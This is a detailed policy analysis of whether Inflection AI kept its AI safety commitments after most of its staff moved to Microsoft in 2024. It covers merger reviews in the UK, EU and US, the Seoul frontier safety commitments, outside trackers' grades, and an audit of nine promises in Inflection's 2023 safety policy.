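Suleyman's group began releasing its own models in 2025. In August it introduced MAI-1-preview, the first large language model Microsoft AI had trained from start to finish. In November Suleyman announced a superintelligence team within the division, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Once the group trained its own models, Microsoft could no longer rely on OpenAI for the model-level tests. But under the framework, only models that show early signs of at least one of the three capabilities undergo the deeper tests, whereas Inflection had promised a safety review of every candidate model.

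### Britain's test for when a team is a business

The CMA had to decide whether a set of job offers and a licence could be a merger. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a merger requires two "enterprises" to come under common ownership or control. The Act defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. This definition does not require a legal entity to change hands, so the CMA could find a merger even though nobody had bought Inflection.

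A firm that acquires only "bare assets", such as equipment or individual recruits, has not acquired an enterprise. To decide whether Microsoft had acquired one, the CMA applied a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling on the ferry company SeaFrance. It first asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by acquiring the same assets separately on the open market. It then asked whether the extra benefit came from those assets having worked together at Inflection. The CMA also looked for economic continuity, meaning that the acquirer carries on some of the old business. Under its guidance, a group of employees and their know-how can be enough to count as an enterprise.

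Microsoft objected that it had only hired people in a free labour market. It argued that Inflection's consumer and business activities were inseparable, and that Microsoft was not continuing the combined business. Inflection had kept Pi and its intellectual property and could license both to anyone.

The CMA answered that the job offers had depended on the waiver, and that almost the whole core team had moved, regardless of how each contract ended. The Act required only part of Inflection's activities to continue, and the team was still developing consumer AI at Microsoft. Microsoft had gained a group with established projects, priorities and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring people who had not worked together. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have been an enterprise even without the licence.

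The disagreement is over whether Inflection's business was a chatbot with users, most of which stayed behind, or the ability to develop models and chatbots, most of which went to Microsoft. The CMA took the second view because AI technology quickly becomes outdated, and intellectual property is unlikely to keep its value unless an expert team continues to develop the product. The same reasoning applies to a safety policy, which also needs people who can test new models and respond to new kinds of misuse. However, under merger law, the CMA's finding only gave it the power to review the deal. The finding did not transfer any of Inflection's obligations to Microsoft, and the CMA treated what remained of Inflection as a third party.

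The regulator needed a second ground for jurisdiction. Inflection's British turnover was too low, so the CMA used the share-of-supply test, under which the merging businesses must together supply at least 25% of some product in the UK. It counted web visits to 14 chatbots in February 2024 and found a combined share of 60–70%. Nearly all of that came from ChatGPT, which the CMA attributed to Microsoft because of its influence over OpenAI. Copilot and Pi each had at most 5%. On this measure, the deal would have failed the test if the hiring company had not had a popular chatbot.

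On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal after a first-phase investigation. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots, and its share of visits was not growing. Inflection regarded emotional intelligence as Pi's main strength, but competitors either did not know the product well or thought others could match it. The CMA therefore saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

The CMA's decision mentions safety only as a feature of products. The CMA lists it with speed and efficiency among the ways to assess a model, and some competitors mentioned it alongside price and accuracy. The CMA also notes that developers add safeguards when they turn a model into a chatbot. The decision does not discuss Inflection's safety policy, its White House commitments or who would carry them out. A merger review covers quality as well as price, so it could in principle consider whether less competition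 would make products less safe. But a company can break a safety promise even if competition does not change.

### The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands

The European Commission (2024) also regarded the deal as a merger. It found that Microsoft had received all the assets needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for AI models and chatbots. Inflection had announced on the day of the deal that it would shift its focus to its AI studio business, and the Commission saw this as further evidence of a lasting change in the market.

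The deal was too small for the European Commission's normal thresholds, so the Commission invited member states to refer the case to it, and seven did. On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that a country cannot refer a merger that it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the matter on 18 September without a decision.

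Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then considered whether it could review the deal on its own. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it called the deal a "de facto takeover" of Inflection. The price exceeded the €400 million threshold that Germany had introduced for valuable companies with little revenue. But the law also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany, and the authority found that Pi had too few users there. It ended its proceedings in November 2024.

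The Dutch authority, one of those that had asked for a review, published its concerns in ACM's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*. It described Pi as a chatbot that offers emotional support and advice, which is the kind of product where users might care most about a safety team. Yet its concerns were that Microsoft might have removed an innovative competitor and left consumers with less choice. It asked for a power to call in smaller deals for review. (The Dutch account also says that Microsoft obtained the intellectual property rights to Pi and its model, whereas the CMA, which examined the agreements, found only a non-exclusive licence.)

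None of these three European authorities mentioned Inflection's safety promises in its announcement. Their reviews ended on questions of jurisdiction, before any had assessed the deal's effects. WilmerHale notes that in August 2025 the outgoing head of the Commission's antitrust department reportedly said that it was encouraging member states to refer acqui-hires that fall below the EU thresholds. Since the Illumina ruling, member states can refer such a deal only if their own law allows them to review it.

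### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Benton Institute's *FTC Opens Antitrust Probe of Microsoft AI Deal* summarises June 2024 news reports that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a government review. Microsoft said it was confident it had met its reporting obligations.

The FTC also began a much broader investigation of Microsoft. Late in 2024 it demanded data on the company's AI operations going back to 2016, and staff were still meeting other companies about the case in March 2025, after the change of administration, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) describes new demands to at least half a dozen competitors. By then the investigation concerned whether Microsoft illegally monopolises large parts of the business software market with its cloud and AI products.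 Progress in that investigation does not show that the FTC is still pursuing the separate question of whether the Inflection deal needed a filing.

The FTC's public position on hire-and-license deals in general hardened during 2026. In January its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, signalled closer scrutiny, which Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) says applies especially to deals that pair the hiring with a licence, access to data or another commercial agreement. In February several US senators wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department that such transactions "function as de facto mergers" (quoted in Torys, 2026).

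Two FTC officials went further in March. A senior member of the antitrust staff argued that the deals clearly involve acquiring assets covered by US antitrust law (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said the deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The first claim matters more for deals that have already closed, because US authorities can challenge an anticompetitive acquisition whether or not it required a filing. That claim also conflicts with the FTC's own long-standing treatment of non-exclusive licences.

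The FTC has acknowledged that its rules may need to change. Its *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), issued jointly with the Justice Department in March, describes deals that combine licences with hiring and leave a start-up "intact but not competitively viable". The two agencies ask whether the filing rules adequately capture such deals and say they are evaluating changes to both the form and the regulations. Comments were due by 26 May. A new form alone would not be enough, since companies that believe a deal is exempt do not fill one in.

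In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC was "actively studying" whether its existing tools were sufficient. He said the agency had become better at finding these deals before they closed, when staff can still ask for information and establish whether an arrangement resembles a merger. Undoing a completed deal is much harder. Neither the interview nor the request for comment reports an outcome for the Inflection inquiry.

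The FTC's questions so far concern competition. None of the 24 numbered questions in its request for comment is about promises a start-up has made to governments or users, and those that mention AI are about its use in preparing merger filings. But if FTC staff now learn of deals before they close, they could write to both companies about the start-up's existing promises, as they did in the WhatsApp case.

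## Inflection signs the Seoul commitments and leaves the frontier, May 2024 to February 2025

Inflection made another safety pledge two months after most of its staff had left in the Microsoft deal. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that Inflection and fifteen other companies had agreed to the Seoul commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Inflection did not publish one. By then White had turned the company towards business customers and said it would stop competing on next-generation models. Inflection may therefore have broken its promise, or it may no longer have had anything for a framework to cover.

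Unlike Inflection's earlier promises, White's management made this one itself, so it could not attribute the promise to its predecessors. The people who had moved to Microsoft had no part in it. Microsoft signed the same text for itself, so it had no commitment to inherit from Inflection.

### Who agreed on Inflection's behalf

The UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes Hoffman on Inflection's behalf. He sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft. The release quotes the chief executives of Cohere and Zhipu, but it does not mention White, Inflection's chief executive, or identify who formally agreed to the commitments for Inflection.

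Hoffman called the commitments a crucial step in managing the most severe risks. Another passage under his name mentions looking forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the French summit. It falls outside the quotation marks, probably by mistake, since the release names no other speaker. "Our safety framework" could mean a document that Inflection still had to write, or the safety policy it had published in October 2023.

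The British government described the sixteen signatories as the most significant AI companies in the world, but did not mention that one of them, Inflection, had just lost most of its staff to another. In *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary promises were enough. The magazine pointed to a Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had yet to provide access for it. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

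On 20 May, the day before governments announced the Seoul commitments, White (2024) introduced Inflection's chief technology, operating and product officers in *Redefining the Future of AI*. None of them had safety in their title. White also claimed that Inflection's language model was among the five most competent in the world. Neither this post nor the accompanying press release, Inflection AI's *Inflection Redefines the Future of AI*, mentions the commitments, though the company may have been waiting for the governments to announce them.

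### What the Seoul commitments require

The signatories committed to develop and deploy their frontier AI responsibly, and to show this by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks. The copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered clauses. For a company in Inflection's position, these clauses would have meant roughly the following.

| Clause | What the signatories promised | What it would have meant for Inflection |
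|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Staff or outside experts able to test models for severe risks |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain them and give examples | Written decisions, which Inflection could make without training anything new |
| III | Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, including by securing unreleased weights | A fuller account of its security measures |
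| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy it | A stopping rule for severe risks, which its 2023 policy lacked |
| V | Keep investing in their ability to do all this | A continuing expense for a company that was cutting costs |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Replacing any safety staff who had left |
| VII | Tell the public how they are carrying out the promises | Regular publication |
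| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance | Naming its outside testers, or saying that it had none |

The loss of a company's staff affects Clause VI most directly. The clause sets no minimum headcount or budget, and what counts as "sufficient" presumably depends on the models a company builds. A firm of a few dozen people could comply if someone was responsible for the work and had the means to do it.

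Under clause VII, signatories may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home government, which for Inflection was the US government. The exception covers only the details of how a company carries out its promises, so signatories are still expected to publish a framework.

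The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as versatile, general-purpose AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and every mention of a model in them refers only to frontier models. This is in one respect broader than the White House scope clause, which required a model to be more powerful than the frontier, because a model that only equals the most advanced ones also qualifies. But the text names no reference models, so the standard rises as the field advances, and a model can fall out of scope without itself changing. The text also does not appoint anyone to decide whether a model qualifies.

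The commitments contain no provision for a merger, a change of control, the loss of key staff or withdrawal. The closest they come is acknowledging that signatories' approaches may evolve, in which case signatories are to explain the change and their reasons in public updates. A company that decided it no longer needed a framework would seem to owe at least that explanation.

Inflection does not appear to have left the scheme either. The UK government has recorded one update to its page for the commitments, on 7 February 2025, when it added organisations to the list. METR counted four companies that had joined since Seoul.

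### From a consumer chatbot to business software

On the day of the Microsoft deal, Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) assured Pi's users that the company's privacy and data policies "remain in place and unchanged", but gave no such assurance about its safety policy. The company planned to build, test and adapt custom models for commercial customers, and to offer Inflection-2.5 on Azure and other cloud services.

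The new management's immediate problem was the cost of running Pi. Mittal (2025), the company's chief technology officer, describes this period in *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot*. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, were the company's largest expense. Inflection removed Pi from WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal and kept only the web and mobile versions. User numbers fell, but many of the most loyal users moved to the mobile app and discovered its voice mode. People say more when they talk than when they type, so costs stayed higher than expected.

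In August 2024 the company limited free use of Pi. According to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024), Inflection had until recently considered closing the consumer version. White said the limits would affect people who sent many messages a minute for hours at a time. Inflection also let users export their conversations, which they could then use with another company's model. White said the company had 50 to 70 employees at the start of the year and was getting closer to that size again.

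Inflection then bought two small companies, BoostKPI, which analysed business data, and Jelled.AI, which built AI personas and a memory system for organisations. Mittal describes these purchases before reporting that Inflection "resumed training pipelines" and experimented with smaller models suited to businesses. Training had evidently stopped for a while, though Mittal gives no dates. During the pause, the company would have had few new models to assess under clause I, but it could still have written the thresholds for clause II.

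Inflection released Inflection-3.0, its first new generation of models under White, on 7 October 2024. It came in two versions, one for Pi's style of conversation and one for following instructions precisely. Both had context windows that were small for the time. They could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, according to Maginative's *Inflection AI Unveils Enterprise Offering with New Inflection 3.0 Models*.

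A year earlier, Inflection had said it was setting up a process to publish safety documentation with each new model. *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise* (White, 2024) describes the new system's data security, price and performance, but not how Inflection tested the models' behaviour. Inflection's developer page lists "safety" among the Pi model's features but includes no test results or known limitations. The company may have given customers more information privately, but judging by the two places a developer would look first, it did not carry out the plan for this release.

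The new business also changed what a safety team could do after launch. Customers could adapt the models and run them on their own servers, so that no data left their network. In Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), White said a wealth management firm was using the technology this way. As with Inflection-2.5 on Azure, the safety team's round-the-clock monitoring would not cover these users. Mittal lists safety models made for businesses and the encryption of models in storage and use among the achievements. The encryption is relevant to the security measures in clause III, but Mittal does not connect the encryption or the safety models to the Seoul commitments.

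In November 2024, White said that Inflection would stop competing to build next-generation AI models. The company had signed the commitments six months earlier, and its framework was due in less than three months. White qualified this statement in March 2025. He told Tech Brew that Inflection would not join a race to build systems with 500,000 or a million GPUs, and that he considered the pursuit of artificial general intelligence a distraction. But the company was still making models that were larger than its previous ones and, in his words, "state-of-the-art". He also counted Inflection among seven companies leading the construction of frontier models. Earlier that month, Mittal had written that a new family of models was in its final stages of testing.

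Inflection has since returned to the consumer market. In July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) launched Pi Journeys, a version of the chatbot for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or a carer, and a research arm called Inflection AI Labs. It remains a public benefit corporation. The company says Pi runs on "custom fine-tuned models", meaning existing models that it has trained further, but does not specify who made the originals. Pi 3.1, a preview version on its developer page, is built on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta is a Seoul signatory, so the first assessment of severe risks in such a model would fall to Meta, and Inflection would have to consider what its further training had changed. Inflection does not seem to have stopped training its own models altogether. In a notice dated December 2025, Inflection AI (2025) still refers to developing new language models and evaluating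 their potential risks beforehand.

The company has published safety documents since the deal, but they concern Pi's users rather than severe risks. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) describes how Pi responds to talk of suicide or self-harm, under a California law on companion chatbots. Inflection AI's *Transparency & Content Moderation Policy* (2025) lists areas such as violent extremism, elections and child safety, and mentions a safety team. Neither sets a threshold for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. White, in *AI Safety*, cites a Northeastern University study of how AI systems handle questions about suicide and self-harm. Pi was the only system tested that gave nothing but contacts and resources for getting help in both test cases. This is a good result for a companion chatbot and evidence that safety work continued after most of the original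 team had left, but it provides little evidence about the risks the Seoul commitments address.

### The missed deadline

The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A week earlier, Inflection AI had said in a press release about a new appointment that it was "refounded" in March 2024 with a mission centred on businesses. It published no safety framework by the deadline, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the signatories without one in December 2025.

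If a company promised to publish a document and nobody can find it, the company has not kept its promise, unless the promise no longer applied. But silence about testing does not prove a breach.

The summit's agenda had changed in the meantime. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says that one of the original aims of the series was to give leading companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and notes that France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit. The change may have reduced the pressure on companies that had nothing to present, but it did not release anyone from the promise, because the commitments used the summit only to set a deadline.

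### Whether Inflection broke the promise

The argument for a breach is that each signatory agreed to publish a framework by the summit, and the text includes no exception for companies that change strategy. The British press release states more plainly that companies "will each publish" a framework where they had not already done so. Inflection had lost most of its staff and announced its turn to business customers two months before it agreed. If it doubted that it would build another frontier model, it could have declined to sign or asked for a condition.

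By March 2025, METR's list of twelve companies with frameworks included several that were not leading the field, among them Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere, which, like Inflection, sells models to businesses. A small team today could start from METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are "not yet at the forefront". It begins with preliminary tests that need few resources and adds more demanding measures as models become more capable. Such a framework can be useful before a company has a frontier model because it settles in advance what would trigger more testing.

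Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) would be a reasonable first draft of a framework, but it does not meet the terms of the commitments. It requires tests before launch but does not set a level of risk at which the company would stop, which clauses II and IV demand. Inflection might answer that it had already published a framework, since the press release allowed for earlier documents and the policy was on the British government's list of company policies. But the policy was about fifteen months old by the time of the summit, and it described a safety team from before the Microsoft deal.

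The better defence relies on the definition of frontier AI. The signatories promised to show how they had developed "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly. A company without such models has nothing to show, and no model to which it could apply a threshold for intolerable models. Inflection's latest public models in February 2025 were the two from October, which it sold for their conversational style and their obedience to instructions. By then, leading developers had released models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, and Inflection had not published results showing that its own models matched them. On this reading, Inflection's promise lapsed as leading models advanced beyond its own, and White's statement in November only confirmed this.

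This defence is strong for February 2025 but weaker for May 2024. Willison had written in March 2024 that Inflection-2.5 belonged in the same class as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus if the company's claims held up, and White placed Inflection's model in the world's top five the day before the announcement. If Inflection-2.5 did match the best models, the commitments covered it when Inflection signed. If it fell slightly short, as the company's own description implied, the commitments may have applied to none of Inflection's models from the start. Neither Hoffman nor the British government presented the signing that way. The view that Inflection promised nothing in May should need better support than a strict reading of "match".

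White's remarks in March 2025 raise a different problem, because a company can hardly tell customers and journalists that it leads in frontier models while telling safety researchers that it builds none. But the definition depends on what the models can do, and an interview is poor evidence of that. The only benchmark result Mittal cited for the new family was a "top-tier" score on HellaSwag, an older test of common sense on which leading models were already scoring close to the maximum. The remarks are better evidence that Inflection had not ruled itself out as a frontier developer, which is a reason to want a framework in place before its next model.

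The commitments' duties to test models, monitor thresholds and hold back a dangerous model depend on having a frontier model. For Inflection, these duties had probably lapsed by February 2025, but they could apply again if it trained a model that matched the best. The duty to publish applies to the organisation itself and has a fixed deadline. Inflection accepted this duty when its new strategy was already under way, did not withdraw and gave no public explanation. It is fairer to say that Inflection broke this promise than that the promise lapsed, although the definition of frontier AI gives the company a reasonable defence.

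The breach was probably not very harmful, because Inflection was building models well behind the most dangerous ones. Inflection could also have easily avoided it by publishing a few pages that said it had no frontier model, how it would know if that changed, and which risks would then make it stop. White told Tech Brew that being a public benefit corporation "gives people a way to at least ask us" why they should trust the company, and those pages would have given them part of an answer.

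## Who still checks Inflection's promises, 2025 and 2026

Several groups outside the companies track AI safety promises, but few of them still cover Inflection. METR lists it as a Seoul signatory without a safety framework. Other groups grade only published frameworks or the largest developers, so they leave out Inflection, which has shrunk and published no framework. Academic researchers gave Inflection 11 points out of 30 for the White House commitments, partly based on documents from before the Microsoft deal. No outside group appears to have checked the safety policy of October 2023. The public record does not show that Inflection has fully kept any of its nine testable promises since the deal.

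### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

In December 2025 METR listed six signatories that had not published a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It treated IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.

METR's list gives no reasons for a missing framework, so Inflection, which had lost most of its staff before it signed, appears in the same way as Mistral, a leading European developer. METR says these organisations have "not yet" published a framework, which is generous to Inflection, whose framework was ten months late. But the simple format also means that a signatory stays on the list whatever happens to its staff.

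A company can leave the second group by publishing a fairly weak document. In METR's comparison of the twelve published frameworks, only nine set capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment. Inflection's 2023 policy at least barred the launch of any model that failed the company's internal standards, but METR does not count it as a framework.

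The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations received an F. In its summary of the same tracker, the ITU counted six companies that complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short.

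Neither summary gives Inflection's grade, but it was very probably an F. Ten of the original sixteen signatories are on METR's list of companies with frameworks. The other six, the same as the number of Fs, are Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, IBM and Samsung. The Midas Project described all sixteen as leading technology organisations and did not mention that Inflection had turned away from building frontier models. An F would be a fair grade for a missing document, but readers could not tell from it whether the company still had any models for the document to cover.

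The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, left Inflection out of its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). The paper covers eight companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are not on METR's list of signatories. The institute evidently chose companies for their importance rather than for what they had signed.

The institute's method would have suited Inflection quite well. It classifies a company's framework as substantially implemented, still being implemented, or unclear in its implementation. The institute relies partly on companies' answers to a survey, so it can learn things that they have not published.

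The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) added Mistral and ranked it last. Mistral responded that the method does not suit how it develops models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral's inclusion shows that a company without a framework can still be graded if it is prominent enough. The index does not appear to include Inflection.

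Studies that grade the frameworks themselves similarly leave out companies that haven't published one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the twelve published frameworks and finds their commitments so vague that it is hard to determine whether companies have kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%, three times the current median. A signatory that publishes nothing gets no score, and therefore less attention than one that gets a low score for a poor framework.

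### How researchers scored the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most detailed outside assessment of Inflection. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. They applied all 30 to the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and to Apple, which joined in July 2024.

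The researchers collected blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents that each company had published, and used the AI search tool Perplexity to look for more. They counted evidence available by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

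The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored nothing. (The abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17%, but the individual scores average 23%.)

Inflection scored 36.7%, or 11 points out of 30. Only Apple scored lower, though several companies scored about the same. The other six companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 74%, and none scored below 66%.

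| Commitment | Inflection | Average of all 16 | Reasons for Inflection's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 (0%) | 35% | It mentioned internal and outside testing but gave too little detail, and the tests did not cover every listed risk |
| Sharing information | 1 of 4 (25%) | 53% | It joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, but the researchers found no private sharing with companies or governments |
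| Protecting model weights | 0 of 3 (0%) | 23% | It restricted access to data and code but did not mention weights specifically |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 1 of 2 (50%) | 34% | It ran a closed bug bounty pilot |
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 4 of 4 (100%) | 92% | Its main models do not make audio or images |
| Public reporting | 3 of 7 (43%) | 64% | It described capabilities, limitations and banned uses, but not safety tests or societal risks |
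| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 (50%) | 55% | It gave its safety team real powers and worked with the child-safety group Thorn |
| AI for major social problems | 0 of 3 (0%) | 35% | The researchers found no relevant evidence |

Inflection received four of its eleven points for a promise it had no occasion to break. The pledge exempts the default voices of AI assistants, so it does not cover Pi's voice mode. Without those four indicators, Inflection would have 7 points out of 26, or 27%. Many other companies received the same points by default, so removing the indicators would lower their scores too.

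Inflection's score for bug bounties looks too harsh. Under the White House text, companies could either set up a bounty or include AI systems in an existing one, but the researchers scored each option as a separate indicator. Inflection earned the first point with its pilot and lost the second because it had no older scheme to extend.

### How the study treats the Microsoft deal

The researchers made no allowance for the deal and did not mention it in their main text or in the table explaining Inflection's scores. They assessed each company on its main model at the end of 2024. Inflection's was Inflection-3.0, released more than six months after most of the staff had left. Much of the evidence is older than the model. Of the seven points that Inflection did not receive by default, the researchers based four entirely on documents it published in 2023. They cited something it published after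 the deal for only one of the seven.

This matters most for the indicator on whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection earned that point. Inflection earned it because its October 2023 policy authorised the safety team to block malicious users and limit the harm from newly discovered flaws. The researchers did not establish whether the team's members were still at the company by the end of 2024 or had been replaced, so Inflection may have earned the point for a team that had already left.

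The point for reporting limitations has the same problem. The researchers say a limitation must be specific to the model, but they cite the 2023 policy, which was written a year before Inflection-3.0 came out and could hardly describe that model's weaknesses.

Scoring Inflection twice, once for March 2024 and once for December, would have avoided mixing the two periods, but it might not have shown a decline. The 2023 documents earned no points for red-teaming, so Inflection's score was already low based on evidence from before the deal.

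Inflection's commitments are also limited in scope. The company signed the July 2023 version, in which five of the eight promises apply only to models beyond the industry frontier. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this clause to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. A small company's improved models could easily have been covered by the September version but not the July one.

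Wang and colleagues scored every company on its main model, whichever version it had signed. They acknowledge that the two versions differ but keep indicators that may not apply. For Inflection, 19 of the 30 indicators belong to the five restricted promises. The company earned three points, or 27%, on the other eleven, which applied regardless of how powerful its models were. Applying the pledge to models outside its scope therefore does not fully explain the low total.

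### Why a zero does not prove a broken promise

A company scored zero on an indicator when the researchers did not find enough public evidence that it had kept that part of the promise. A zero could mean that the company did nothing, acted without saying so, or published a document that the researchers missed. They acknowledge that companies bury documents deep in their websites or withdraw them.

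Inflection scored 0% for protecting model weights, but it had declined to list all its security measures, so it may have guarded its weights carefully without saying how. The researchers accept that complete openness about security could weaken it, but note that at least one company met each indicator, so some disclosure is possible.

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about how they were keeping their promises. A score of zero on that commitment is closer to evidence of a breach than a zero on the others, because companies had promised to publish. Inflection missed four of its seven points, including those for safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests. But the commitment applied only to models beyond the frontier, which Inflection's probably were not.

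In July 2024, a year after the pledge, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done since. Wang and colleagues report that Inflection was the only one that did not answer. The question came four months after the Microsoft deal, when new management was running the company with far fewer people. Inflection's silence shows that an outsider could not easily get an account of its promises, but not that it had abandoned them.

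The researchers suggest that companies could publish a progress report six months after making such commitments. Inflection's would have been due in January 2024, two months before the deal. It would have recorded what the original team was doing, so later observers could see what had changed.

### An audit of Inflection's 2023 safety policy

Inflection AI's October 2023 policy contains nine promises specific enough to test. The audit below compares them with what the company has published since and with the evidence Wang and colleagues collected up to the end of 2024. "Not found" means that neither source contains any sign that the promise was kept.

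| No. | Promise | Before the deal in March 2024 | Since the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An independent safety team can block a launch | Inflection described the team and its powers; no known launch that it stopped | Job advertisements and a content policy refer to safety work or staff | Some safety staff probably exist; their independence cannot be determined |
| 2 | Outside experts red-team models, with work extending to CBRN risks | Inflection described some tests but published no results | Not found | Cannot be determined |
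| 3 | The safety team monitors misuse around the clock | Inflection said that it did | No public account; not possible for models on customers' own servers | Cannot be determined for Pi |
| 4 | The bug bounty opens more widely by the end of 2023 | Closed pilot only | Not found | Apparently missed before the deal |
| 5 | Inflection publishes a technical safety paper | Not found | Not found | Apparently dropped |
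| 6 | Safety documentation accompanies each new model | Unclear, as the process was still being set up | Missing from the announcement and developer page for Inflection-3.0 | Apparently dropped by October 2024 |
| 7 | Research on the effects of personal AI appears "as we enter 2024" | Not found | Inflection opened a research arm in July 2026 | Apparently missed before the deal |
| 8 | A public page lists known limitations, with updates | Inflection said the page existed and that it updated it | No sign of an updated list | Probably kept before; cannot be determined since |
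| 9 | The legal team and chief executive review all training data | Inflection said that they did | No public account | Cannot be determined |

As far as the public record shows, Inflection had already missed two deadlines before the Microsoft deal, while Suleyman and the original staff were still there. It had set itself a deadline of the end of 2023 for widening the bug bounty, eleven weeks before the deal, and had promised its research on personal AI for about the same time. The deal may have turned these delays into cancellations, since most of the people who could have finished the work then left.

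The evidence is stronger on bug bounties than on safety research. Wang and colleagues looked specifically for bug bounties and found only the closed pilot. Their indicator on safety research covered tools and evaluations, so their search might have missed a paper on psychology. Inflection belonged to a safety working group at MLCommons, an industry body that produces AI benchmarks, but the researchers found no evidence of what Inflection contributed.

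The clearest change after the deal is that Inflection released Inflection-3.0 without the safety documentation it had promised. The company was still setting up the process for this documentation in October 2023, so the new management may have inherited the promise as one of many unfinished projects. Inflection did not tell the public that it had stopped this work.

The technical safety paper had no deadline, and Inflection could in theory still publish it. But the company called the paper its "next milestone" in October 2023 and has since changed its managers, customers and models, so the promise cannot be considered pending indefinitely.

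Job advertisements provide the best recent evidence about the safety team. In one that was online in March 2026, Inflection AI said it continued to view trust and safety as "foundational". Another, online in February 2026, was for a *Product Lead, Safety Systems & Trust*, who would lead product work on safety. Inflection would be unlikely to recruit for such a post if it had given up safety work altogether.

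These advertisements do not show whether the safety team is still independent, which is the central part of promise 1. A "product lead" for safety could work alongside an independent team, or could belong to a function inside product development that has replaced it. The advertisements also describe positions the company wants to fill rather than the staff it has.

Promises 2 and 3 are hard to assess both before and after the deal. The main evidence that Inflection did the work before the deal is its own statements from 2023, and outside testers have not published confirmation. The evidence does not show that the original company kept these promises and the remaining company broke them. Most of the staff left, which makes it more doubtful that the work continued at the same level, but the public record contains no direct comparison.

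Inflection's business has also changed what promise 9 can cover, because Meta selected the original training data for the Llama model behind Pi 3.1. Inflection's lawyers can review the data the company adds but have no control over Meta's selection. Inflection can still keep the promise if it covers only data that Inflection uses. If it covers everything that went into the model, Inflection would depend on Meta for part of the review.

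### The promises that remain online

In a July 2023 post on the White House commitments, Inflection said that a safety paper was on its way. The post was still on the company's website in June 2026, and a reader could not tell from it that the managers who promised the paper had moved to Microsoft.

In June 2026 the UK government's page of AI developers' safety policies also still listed Inflection's 2023 policy, alongside those of Amazon, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government had said that publishing these policies would help show how companies were putting their commitments into practice, and that its own accompanying guidance would need regular updates. The page makes Inflection's promises easy to find, but does not show that the company still follows them.

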